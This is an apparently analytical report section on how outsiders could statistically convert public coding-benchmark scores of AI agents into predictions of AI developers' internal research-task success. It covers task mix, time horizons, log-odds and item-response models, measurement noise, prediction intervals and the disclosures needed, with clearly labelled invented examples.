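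METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models because every passing change in the earlier study had that problem. But the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a change after review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't treat the 24-point difference as a limit on ability. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the difference could be smaller or larger today.

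The difference may also vary between models. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, so switching from tests to human review could change how the models rank. METR found that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this is weak evidence. Among only the models that were the best when released, the figure falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

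A public test and Monorepo-Bench both use hidden tests, so both may overestimate how much code is usable. None of this implies a 24-point gap between them. The overestimate matters when outsiders compare a public pass rate with success on real work, which OpenAI judges with a classifier. If the classifier is as strict as a maintainer, the public score will be too high. Faulty tests that reject correct code lower the public score.

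### The mix of work

OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at some kinds of work than at others. In its November 2026 update on research acceleration, OpenAI gave estimated success rates for monitoring training runs, launching them, and writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the update's August to October figures for three broader categories, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, adds figures for two narrower ones.

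| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

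The broad categories may include some of the narrower ones, so a simple average of the list would be meaningless. But work that ends in a code change is mostly near the bottom. A public set made from vLLM pull requests would consist largely of the kind of work OpenAI's agents do worst, and would leave out monitoring and technical questions. Its pass rate could easily be lower than OpenAI's overall internal success rate.

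A simple calculation separates the effect of the work mix from everything else. If *w*_pub and *w*_int are the shares of one kind of work in the public and internal sets, and *p*_pub and *p*_int are the success rates on it, the gap is

Σ(*w*_pub − *w*_int) *p*_int + Σ*w*_pub(*p*_pub − *p*_int),

where each sum runs over all kinds of work. The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the difference in success on similar work.

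Suppose the internal work is half monitoring and half serving code, and the model solves them at OpenAI's rates of 79% and 25%. The internal score is then 52%. The public set contains only serving code, and the model solves 40% of it, so the gap is −12 points. The difference in task mix accounts for −27 points, but the public score on serving code is 15 points higher than the internal one. An outsider who saw only the −12 might conclude that the public tasks were too hard, when they were easier than the matching internal work.

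OpenAI's figures are useful for this kind of rough correction, but they don't measure how good agents are at each kind of work in general, because researchers chose which tasks to delegate. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, which would explain part of the difference between 79% and 25%. To separate these effects, OpenAI would need to publish success rates by kind of work within each level of difficulty, or give agents a random sample of its researchers' tasks.

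The choice of tasks also makes the trend over time harder to interpret. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI cautions that part of this rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. A public score of 40% would have been 17 points above the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 6 points below it in October, so the public and internal scores need to cover the same models and months.

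Agents can be useful even when their success rate is low. Infobae also describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Researchers can correct an agent's work or finish it themselves, and unaided success rates don't measure that benefit.

### Task length

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so a public set of short tasks will usually produce higher scores than an internal set of long ones. In OpenAI's October estimates, the success rate was 11 points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks.

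The size of human solutions varies widely across public task sets. They changed about 17 lines of code on average in METR's SWE-bench Verified sample, 107 in SWE-Bench Pro and 1,818 in InfraDev. Lines of code are only a rough guide to how long a task takes, since one difficult bug may need a single changed line, but a hundredfold difference in size probably means a large difference in time.

To calculate a time horizon, METR records how long people take on each task, then fits a curve for the model's chance of success. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

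*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls with length. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve gives an 80% chance. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If β is 1, it is a quarter as long.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam reports that METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, was four hours. He calculated that the equivalent for real work inside AI companies was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. METR's figure is about 15 times the OpenAI figure and 27 times the Google figure. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for tools that failed.

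OpenAI's published rates give a similar result. If the 46% applies to tasks of about 2.8 hours and the 35% to tasks of about 5.7 hours, the curve through both points crosses 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at 16 minutes. This check is rough because it extrapolates from two points to much shorter tasks and makes no adjustment like Naam's.

The definition of human time might explain most of the difference from METR's result. METR uses the time that a generally skilled programmer needs, but a researcher who knows the code can be much faster. Naam cites an estimate that such a researcher could be up to ten times faster. Dividing METR's four hours by ten gives 24 minutes, which is fairly close to his 16 minutes. A classifier estimated OpenAI's times, so they may also contain errors.

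The tasks differ too. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats METR's own list of ways its tasks are unrealistic. A program can score every task, none involves working with other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Real research tasks may have unclear goals or depend on a colleague's unfinished work.

A few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. Suppose β is 1 and 10% of real tasks are impossible at every length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent has to solve 89% of the possible ones, which halves its 80% horizon from *h*/4 to *h*/8. Its 50% horizon falls by only a fifth. Naam's adjustment therefore matters, and comparisons at 80% can make the agent's horizon on real work look much further below its benchmark horizon than comparisons at 50% do.

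The models also differ. METR's figure is for one Anthropic model, while OpenAI's researchers used OpenAI's models, probably several. For newer models, Naam estimated METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. These estimates were 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI. That comparison relies on a past relationship between the index and METR's results, so it is weaker than one based on a measured horizon.

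METR's measurements are not very precise either. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left that could show where it would start to fail.

METR has since extended the suite, and in November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. This supports the view that tests with clear right answers overestimate how well agents would do on research that depends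 on judgement.

An outsider can't convert a ratio between time horizons directly into a gap in percentage points. To measure that gap, they need the same model's success rates on public and internal tasks of similar length, with human time measured the same way for both.

### Why the gap has no fixed sign

Prior exposure to the public solutions always raises the public score, and public tests that reject correct code always lower it. The other causes can raise or lower it, depending on how the public and internal set-ups differ.

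| Cause | Raises the public score relative to the internal one | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar code | The model knows the public repository from training | The developer trained the model on its private code |
| Limits and harness | Outsiders allow more time, money or computing | The developer allows more |
| Requests | Public requests contain more detail | Internal prompts and hints contain more |
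| Success criterion | Public tests accept work that the internal grader would reject | The internal grader accepts work that public tests would reject |
| Work mix | The public set has more of the work that agents do well | The internal set has more of it |
| Task length | Public tasks are shorter | Internal tasks are shorter |

The sign of the gap can therefore depend on which internal result outsiders choose. GPT-6 Sol's 38.9% on InfraDev is 14 points above OpenAI's estimate for inference and serving code and 40 points below its estimate for monitoring training runs. Neither difference is a properly matched gap, because the models and conditions differ, but no single correction could remove both.

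A gap close to zero doesn't prove that the public tasks are a good match for the internal ones. If familiar code adds 12 points to the public score and a tight budget removes 12, the two scores will be equal until someone raises the budget.

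## Fitting a conversion from public scores to internal ones

The gap between public and internal scores varies by model, so outsiders can't measure it once and subtract it. They need a rule fitted to anchor models, which are models with scores on both tests. Nobody appears to have published enough matched scores to fit such a rule for an AI developer's internal test, so any numbers below without a cited source are invented.

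### Straight lines and log-odds

Suppose one anchor model scores 20% on the public tasks and 10% on the internal test, and another scores 50% and 35%. The straight line through them has a slope of 25/30, so each extra public point corresponds to about 0.83 internal points. For a new model that scores 70% on the public tasks, the line gives a predicted internal score of about 52%.

A straight line can also give impossible answers. This one predicts an internal score below zero for any model that scores less than 8% publicly. To avoid this, statisticians often work with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and take the logarithm:

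logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The logit is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%, so it stretches the scale near the ends, where each extra point is harder to gain. The conversion is then a straight line between the two logits:

logit(internal) = *a* + *b* logit(public).

The two anchors have public logits of −1.39 and 0, and internal logits of −2.20 and −0.62. The slope *b* is therefore 1.58/1.39, or about 1.14, and *a* is about −0.62. A public score of 70% has a logit of 0.85, which gives an internal logit of 0.35, or an internal score of about 59%.

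| Public score | Straight line | Log-odds line |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.5% | 1.9% |
| 35% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| 70% | 51.7% | 58.6% |
| 90% | 68.3% | 86.8% |

The two lines nearly agree between the anchors and differ by more than 18 points at 90%.

Two anchors are too few to estimate the error of either line, because a line can always fit two points exactly. If the weaker anchor had scored 15% on the internal test instead of 10%, a difference of about two bugs on a 41-bug test, the log-odds line would still have fit both anchors exactly, but its prediction at 70% would have been 52% instead of 59%.

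An outsider with only one or two anchors can fix *b* at 1, which makes the internal odds a constant multiple of the public odds. One anchor is then enough to fit the conversion. With the stronger anchor alone, a public score of 70% converts to 56%. The slope is still uncertain, but it no longer depends on two noisy scores.

Most of the evidence for stretching the scale comes from older work on simpler tests. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that image classifiers' accuracies on an original test set and on a new one fell along a line, and offers a possible explanation in which each classifier has a level of skill and each image a level of difficulty. If the difficulties are also normally distributed, the relation is exactly straight after a probit transform, which stretches the ends of the scale much as the logit does.

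The transform doesn't always help much. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), it raised *R*², the share of the variation that the line explains, from 0.89 to 0.94 on one new test set but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.96 on another. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that two straight segments joined at a bend fitted ImageNet scores almost exactly as well as a probit line. Even a very good fit may therefore not determine the shape of the curve.

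Some failures produce scores that don't follow a straight line in log-odds. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that guesses at random on some share of its inputs. As that share changes, its two accuracies move along a straight line in ordinary percentages, so they can't also follow a straight line on the probit scale. For coding agents, the equivalent would be a harness that crashes at random on a third of runs in both tests, which would multiply both scores by two-thirds. It's better to repair the harness than to adjust the fitted curve for the crashes.

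*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found relations that stayed curved after the transform in datasets where misleading cues happened to accompany the right answers. Memorised solutions in a public task set could plausibly curve the relation between public and internal scores too, since they raise only the public scores.

### Putting models and tasks on one scale

Item response theory, a method from exam testing, uses the result on each task instead of just the total. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, every test-taker has an ability θ and every task a difficulty β, and the chance of success is

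*P* = σ(θ − β), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

The function σ is the inverse of the logit. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance at a task of difficulty 2. Its expected score on a test is the average of its chances across the test's tasks, so once the public and internal task difficulties are on the same scale, the model's ability determines its expected score on both sets.

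Ability and difficulty have no natural zero, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Two tests with no tasks or models in common therefore have unrelated scales, and an ability of 1 on one can't be converted to an ability on the other. Linking the scales requires tasks or models that appear in both tests. Schools often use shared questions, but OpenAI can't share its private tasks, so the link has to come from shared models.

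A third test could in principle link public scores to internal ones. OpenAI runs NanoGPT alongside its private tests, and outsiders could run it alongside their repository tasks, even on different models. Moses (2025) notes in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that the quality of such a link depends on how well the connecting test represents the other two. NanoGPT involves speeding up one small training script, which doesn't represent debugging or pull requests very well.

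Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a version that needs only each model's total score, and it underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

The slope depends on how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks varies. Writing this equation once for the public test and once for the internal one, then eliminating *C*, gives

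logit(internal) = (α_int/α_pub) logit(public) + α_int(*D*_pub − *D*_int).

This is the same log-odds line as before. In the two-anchor case, *b* is above 1 because the internal score rises more steeply with capability than the public score does, and *a* is negative because the internal test is harder.

Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. An outsider could add an internal test as one more benchmark. They would still need anchor models to estimate its slope and difficulty, but each anchor's capability estimate would be based on many public results instead of one.

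Ho and colleagues also predicted METR's time horizons from other scores, which is close to the conversion that outsiders need. Predictions from their capability estimate had an *R*² of 0.85. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified had a negative *R*², meaning its predictions were worse than giving every model the average. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both results, and Ho and colleagues warn that high correlations are much easier to get with so few.

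A broad capability score has a drawback too, because it averages over skills that matter little for research engineering. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that uses images. A conversion based on general capability would not account for developers training a model mainly for code.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, applied the task-by-task method to coding agents. They split ability into a part for the language model and a part for the harness:

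*P* = σ(θ_model + θ_harness − β).

If this holds, an outsider who can't use the developer's harness can estimate how much ability the harness adds and correct for it. The method worked well for new pairings of models and harnesses that Ge and colleagues had already seen separately. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.92 to 0.93, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But Ge and colleagues caution that the effects of model and harness may stop being independent as companies train models together with specialised harnesses. OpenAI's models and Codex may already be an example.

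Predicting results on a new benchmark was much harder. Ge and colleagues estimated each task's difficulty from its description, code, solution and tests, using three other benchmarks to learn what makes a task hard. The best AUC was 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, a test of software optimisation, compared with 0.91 on both for a version fitted with the actual results. AUC measures only how well the method ranks outcomes, so the predicted pass rate could be far too high or low even when the AUC is good.

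Outsiders can't read OpenAI's tasks, so they can't use this method on them. It is more useful for public tasks, where it can reduce the cost of scoring older anchor models. Ge and colleagues simulated choosing the most informative task at each step, which is one the agent has about a 50% chance of solving. Their estimate of an agent's ability before it had attempted any tasks was as accurate as the estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks. The advantage had disappeared after roughly 40 tasks.

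### Equating and predicting

Testing organisations distinguish between equating two forms of the same exam and predicting the score on one exam from another. The Scholastic Assessment Test (SAT), for example, has many forms built to one specification. Equating removes small, unintended differences in difficulty, so that a score means the same whichever form a student took. Moses lists six requirements:

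- Both forms measure the same thing.
- Students take them under the same conditions.
- Both are highly reliable, and equally so.
- No student has a reason to prefer one form, whatever their ability.
- The rule is the same for every group of students.
- Converting a score to the other form and back returns the original score.

A set of vLLM pull requests and OpenAI's debugging test fail at least the first two, and probably the third. Developers would also have a reason to prefer one test, for instance if their model had seen the public solutions. So outsiders are predicting internal scores from public ones, even when the public tasks closely copy the internal format.

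The difference affects the arithmetic. Let μ and σ now stand for the mean and standard deviation of the models' scores on each test, and let ρ be the correlation between the tests. To align the two scales, as in equating, the formula is

internal = μ_int + (σ_int/σ_pub)(public − μ_pub).

The best straight-line prediction multiplies the slope by the correlation:

internal = μ_int + ρ(σ_int/σ_pub)(public − μ_pub).

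Suppose the public scores have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the internal scores have a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 12 points, and ρ is 0.8. A model that scores 80% publicly gets 64% from the first formula and 59% from the second. The second result is closer to the internal mean because part of a very high public score usually reflects luck or skills that the internal test doesn't measure.

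An outsider who wants to predict public scores from internal ones also has to fit a second line, because inverting the first gives the wrong prediction. For a model with an internal score of 59.2%, the second line predicts a public score of 69.2%, whereas inverting the first would give 80%.

The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a review of attempts to connect American school tests, calls this kind of link "projection". It uses "calibration" more narrowly, for tests that share a framework but differ in their specifications. Projection can link tests that measure different things, but it requires test-takers who have taken both, so anchor models are necessary here.

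Such predictions depend on who took the tests. According to Moses, mathematics made up 25% of the combined score on the ACT, another college admissions exam, but 50% of the SAT score it was linked to, so the best conversion differed between men and women. Similarly, a conversion fitted only to OpenAI's models could be consistently wrong for Anthropic's if the two families have different strengths. The National Research Council points out that a bias affecting a whole group doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so running more public tasks wouldn't reduce this error.

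The school studies also suggest how wide the errors can be. In a study of four states, the 95% interval around one student's linked score was almost two standard deviations, too wide to report individual results. Links often worked better for state averages, because individual errors partly cancel. An outsider estimating one new model's internal score faces the harder problem, like estimating the score of one student.

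### Correcting for the mix of work

An outsider who knows what share of the internal tasks falls into each kind of work can adjust the public score before fitting a line. The adjusted score is

Σ*w*_int *p*_pub,

where *w*_int is the internal share of each kind of work and *p*_pub is the model's public pass rate on it.

The previous section combined OpenAI's estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for serving code into an overall rate of 52%, assuming half the work was monitoring. If only a fifth is monitoring, the overall rate falls to 0.2 × 79 + 0.8 × 25, or about 36%. The shares are invented, but the agent's success rate on each kind of work is the same in both cases.

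Reweighting the public tasks to match the internal mix matters when models differ in their balance of strengths. If they all had the same balance, the fitted line would largely correct for the difference in mix. Suppose model A solves 80% of the public monitoring tasks and 20% of the coding tasks, while model B solves 50% of each. On a public set that is half monitoring and half coding, both score 50%, so any conversion based on the total score predicts the same internal score for both. Reweighting the tasks to match an internal mix of 20% monitoring and 80% coding lowers A's score to 32% and leaves B's at 50%.

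Reweighting the public tasks cannot correct for a kind of work that the public set lacks, because there is no pass rate to weight. Suppose the internal work is 70% coding and 30% monitoring, the public set contains only coding, and a model solves 40% of it. The model's score on the full internal mix could be anywhere from 28%, if it fails every monitoring task, to 58%, if it solves them all. Raising the coding weight to 100% gives 40%, but this assumes that the model would also solve 40% of the monitoring tasks.

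Kinds of work with only a few public tasks are nearly as difficult. In a set of ten monitoring and 190 coding tasks, with OpenAI's two rates, the standard error of the total score is about 3 points. Reweighting the set so that monitoring counts for half raises the standard error to 6.6 points, because ten tasks then determine half the score. InfraDev has only one bug-fix task, so reweighting it to match OpenAI's debugging test would give a score of either 0 or 100%.

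### Noise weakens the relation

Random error in either score makes the two tests look less closely related than they are. If ρ_true is the correlation between the models' true scores, the expected correlation between the measured ones is approximately

ρ_observed = ρ_true √(*r*_pub *r*_int),

where *r* is each test's reliability, the share of the variation between measured scores that comes from real differences between models.

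A test's reliability depends on how much the models' true scores vary, as well as on the test's noise. Suppose true scores on the public and internal tests have a correlation of 0.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.5 points on the public test and 6.5 on the internal one. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on each test, the reliabilities are 0.95 and 0.84, and the expected correlation between observed scores is 0.80. For a group of similar models with a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliabilities fall to 0.67 and 0.37, and the expected correlation falls to 0.45. An outsider who compared only recent flagships could easily conclude that a good public test was useless.

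Some of the noise comes from agents behaving differently from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) drew on 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, with three models and two harnesses. The pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. If results on a 41-task test varied as much per task, the standard deviation would be about 5 points.

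The harness also adds variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists retries, timeouts and changes in outside services as further causes, and measures the variation with the intraclass correlation, which compares lasting differences with differences between repeated trials. For a conversion, the lasting differences that matter are between models, so each anchor needs several runs on both tests.

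Dividing the observed correlation by √(*r*_pub *r*_int) should in theory recover the true correlation, but in practice the result is unstable. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* found corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. According to *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, the formula holds only when the errors on the two tests are unrelated. If one faulty tool lowers the same model's score on both tests, the shared error can make the correlation too high.

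Noise in the public score also flattens the fitted line, multiplying its slope by *r*_pub on average. Noise in the internal score makes the slope less certain but doesn't flatten the line. With a true *b* of 1.14 and an *r*_pub of 0.8, the fitted slope would be about 0.91. If the line still passed through the midpoint between the two original anchors, the prediction for a public score of 70% would drop from 59% to 50%.

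The flatter line is still the right one to use for a model that is similar to the anchors and measured in the same way, since an unusually high public score is partly luck. For a new model that really is stronger than all the anchors, the line's prediction will tend to be too low. Deming regression, which allows for error in both scores, can correct the slope if the outsider knows roughly the relative sizes of the two errors. Outsiders can also reduce the run-to-run part of the error in public scores by averaging more runs, which they can do without the developer's help.

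### Floors, ceilings and stronger models

A score of 0% has a logit of minus infinity, and a score of 100% has a logit of plus infinity. A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts, but this gives 0 out of 20 a logit of −3.7 and 0 out of 41 a logit of −4.4, although both scores are 0%. Fitting the log-odds line directly to the numbers of successes and failures is better, and also gives less weight to scores that contain little information.

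That weighting matters because the logit magnifies all differences between scores near 0% or 100%, including those due to noise. On a 41-task test, going from 20 to 22 successes raises the logit by 0.20, while going from 38 to 40 raises it by 1.15. An unweighted fit to the logits would treat the second change as almost six times as large, though either could be luck.

If broken tasks keep the maximum possible score below 100% and the developer has disclosed their share, the outsider should divide each score by that maximum before taking logits. With a maximum of 90%, a score of 81% becomes 90%. Without this correction, the line bends as models approach the maximum, and stronger models seem to have stopped improving. No correction can restore differences that a saturated test such as Monorepo-Bench no longer measures.

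A benchmark that nearly every model fails is just as uninformative, because its scores cover only the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The slope of a conversion fitted to OPQA, where every score was close to zero, would be mostly guesswork.

Outsiders usually most want to predict models beyond the anchors' range, where the choice of line matters most. Links between school tests have had a similar problem at the extremes. One study in the National Research Council's review linked state tests to a national assessment well enough to estimate state averages, but the link was off by about 0.3 standard deviations at the lower end of the scale, an error that more data from the middle of the range wouldn't have fixed.

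### Reporting a range

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a new model's internal score with a stated probability. For *n* anchors, let *x* be the public logit and *y* the internal one. The 95% interval for a new model with public logit *x*₀ is

*a* + *bx*₀ ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)²/Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²).

*s* is the typical size of the anchors' misses, √(Σ(miss²)/(*n* − 2)), and *x̄* is the anchors' average public logit. The 1 under the root allows for the new model's own miss, and 1/*n* allows for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term allows for uncertainty about the line's slope and grows as the new model gets further from the anchors.

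The multiplier *t* depends on the number of anchors. The formula doesn't work with two anchors, because *n* − 2 is zero. The multiplier is 12.7 with three anchors, 3.2 with five and 2.4 with eight, the number of models OpenAI has scored on research debugging.

Suppose an outsider adds three anchors to the original two. The public scores are now 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, and the internal scores are 10, 20, 22, 35 and 48%. The log-odds line barely changes, with *b* at 1.13 and *a* at −0.61, but the points no longer all fall on it, so the outsider can estimate the error from their distances to the line.

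| Public score | Line | Predicted internal score | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Log-odds | 30% | 20–43% |
| 45% | Straight | 32% | 19–44% |
| 70% | Log-odds | 59% | 41–75% |
| 70% | Straight | 54% | 37–71% |

The outsider should calculate the interval in log-odds and then convert its ends to percentages, which keeps it between 0 and 100%. The converted interval is usually not symmetric around the estimate. The outsider could report, "59%, with a 95% prediction interval of 41 to 75%, from a line fitted in log-odds to five anchors with public scores of 20 to 60%. The new model's public score is outside that range, and a straight line fitted to the raw percentages gives 54%."

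When a decision depends on a threshold, the probability of crossing it is more useful than knowing that the central estimate is above it. The same calculation gives this probability. With the log-odds line, this model has about an 89% chance of scoring at least 50% on the internal test.

These intervals account only for the kinds of error seen in the anchors. They are too narrow if the new model has memorised more of the public solutions than the anchors had, if the outsider gave it fewer runs, or if several anchors are versions of the same model and their errors tend to be in the same direction.

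Scale AI's results on public and startup code provide a real example, though not from an AI developer's repository. Fitting a log-odds line to the six pairs of SWE-Bench Pro scores in the previous section gives a *b* of 0.88 and an *a* of −0.69. With this fit, a model that scores 20% on the public set should score about 13% on the startups' code (interval 8 to 21%). The highest public score in the fit is 25.9%, but the best public score has since reached 80.3%. For that score, the log-odds line predicts 63% (35 to 85%) and a straight line predicts 51% (29 to 73%). These intervals are probably too narrow, because two of the six pairs come from GPT-5 at different reasoning settings and the newer model may have run under different limits.

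## Testing the conversion and getting the data it needs

A conversion can fit its anchor models closely and still fail on the next release, because whoever fitted it had already seen the anchors' internal scores. A fair test uses scores left out of the fit. The examples below are invented unless they cite a source.

### Predicting scores that the fit hasn't used

An outsider can begin by leaving out one of the existing anchors, fitting the line to the others, and predicting the missing internal score, then repeating this for each anchor. The table shows the results for the five anchors from the previous section, using the log-odds line. The last column shows predictions from another log-odds line, fitted to release dates instead of public scores, with the models assumed to have come out in this order at equal intervals.

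| Public score | Actual internal score | Predicted from public score | Predicted from release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| 30% | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| 40% | 22% | 27% | 26% |
| 50% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 60% | 48% | 44% | 46% |

Running the public tasks has added nothing here, because the conversion's predictions are off by 2.7 points on average and predictions from release dates are off by only 2.5. If the conversion's errors were much larger than the noise in the internal scores, the public and internal tests would probably be measuring different skills. If the error were large for only one model, the outsider should first check how that model was run.

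The conversion does fairly well on this test with the six pairs of SWE-Bench Pro scores on public and startup code. Predicting each startup score from the other five pairs is off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 5.1 for guessing the average of the other five startup scores. Leaving out both GPT-5 pairs together, so that neither is used to predict the other, raises their average error only from 0.8 to 1.3 points.

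Predicting a later release is harder because the new model is usually stronger than every anchor. Developers normally publish the system card with the model, so outsiders can't run the public tasks before the internal results are out. Outsiders can still publish the fitted line, the task set and the run settings before the release, leaving only the new model's public score to fill in, so that they can't adjust the method once they know the internal results.

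If a conversion predicts its own anchors well but misses the new model, either the line doesn't extend to stronger models or one of the tests has changed. A single miss is weak evidence of either, since a valid 95% interval misses one time in 20. Two misses in the first four releases would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time. Very wide intervals make this test too easy to pass. The range of 41 to 75% in the previous section, for example, would contain the score of almost any plausible successor.

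The conversion therefore also has to predict internal scores more accurately than two simpler forecasts. One extends the trend in internal scores by release date. The other predicts the internal score from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the same anchors. A conversion that can't beat both may still track general ability, but the public tasks give outsiders no extra information about research engineering.

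The outsider should fix these rival forecasts in advance too, because the pace of progress depends on how one measures it. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI had sped up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the Epoch index. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. A release-date trend fitted to models from before October 2025 could therefore be far too low a year later, which would make it too easy to beat.

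A conversion that predicted a few drops like GPT-6 Sol's on research debugging would clearly beat a release-date forecast.

### How a valid conversion goes out of date

The most obvious way is for the developer to retire the internal test, as OpenAI did with Monorepo-Bench. Smaller changes are harder to spot. In a note on its safety benchmarks in the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from older cards directly with the new ones. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because of a misconfiguration. An outsider who had already fitted a line using a faulty score would have to notice the correction and refit the line.

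Solutions to the public tasks get into training data, which raises public scores and makes the conversion predict internal scores that are too high. Developers may also train their models on similar tasks because the public score has become important. Some of that training will improve real engineering skill, so both scores may rise, but the public score will probably rise more. Predictions will also be too high if the public harness improves and the internal one stays the same.

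An outsider can check whether a model was trained on the public tasks by publishing half of the tasks and keeping the other half private. OpenAI used a similar split to test Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. If a new coding model does much better on the published half than on the private half, and the anchors did not, the published half is no longer safe to use. With 100 tasks in each half and a pass rate near 60%, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 7 points, so the comparison can detect only a large effect.

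A reasonable rule for refitting would be:

- When a new internal score appears for the same version of the test, record the miss first, then add the model to the anchors and refit.
- If the score is outside the 95% interval, stop making forecasts until reruns of some anchors have shown whether the public set-up has changed.
- If two releases in a row fall outside the 80% interval on the same side, discard the line. With a valid conversion this would happen about 2% of the time.
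- If the developer changes the internal tasks, grading or harness, start again with scores from the new version only.
- If the public tasks or harness change, rerun every anchor before converting anything.

Outsiders who restart the calibration would probably have to wait for about five scored models, because the interval from three anchors is so wide that it's almost useless. Until then, they would report only the order of the models.

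### What developers would need to disclose

None of the following disclosures would require a developer to publish its private code or the tasks themselves.

| Disclosure | What it fixes | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's result on each task, with anonymous task numbers | Outsiders can compare models task by task and estimate the test's reliability | Rivals learn a little about where the models fail |
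| Kind and length of each task | Outsiders can match the mix of work and the difficulty | Detailed labels may reveal research plans, and human times are costly to measure |
| Harness, reasoning setting, time and token limits | Differences in set-up no longer get mixed up with differences in the tasks | Internal tools and prompting methods may be trade secrets |
| Several runs per task | Outsiders can separate luck from ability | Computing cost |
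| Older models rerun on new tests | The new test has enough anchors from the start | Computing cost, and work to adapt old models to new harnesses |
| Public tasks run in the internal harness | Every model gets a matched pair of scores | Staff time, computing cost, and a stronger temptation to train for the public set |

Running the public tasks in the internal harness would help most, because it removes the largest source of doubt about the gap and works for models that outsiders can't yet use. It needn't cost much. If eight models each tried 200 tasks three times at $5 an attempt, the total would be $24,000. At the median rate of use in August 2026, 40 OpenAI researchers would use that much in a day. Newer models with long time limits would cost more.

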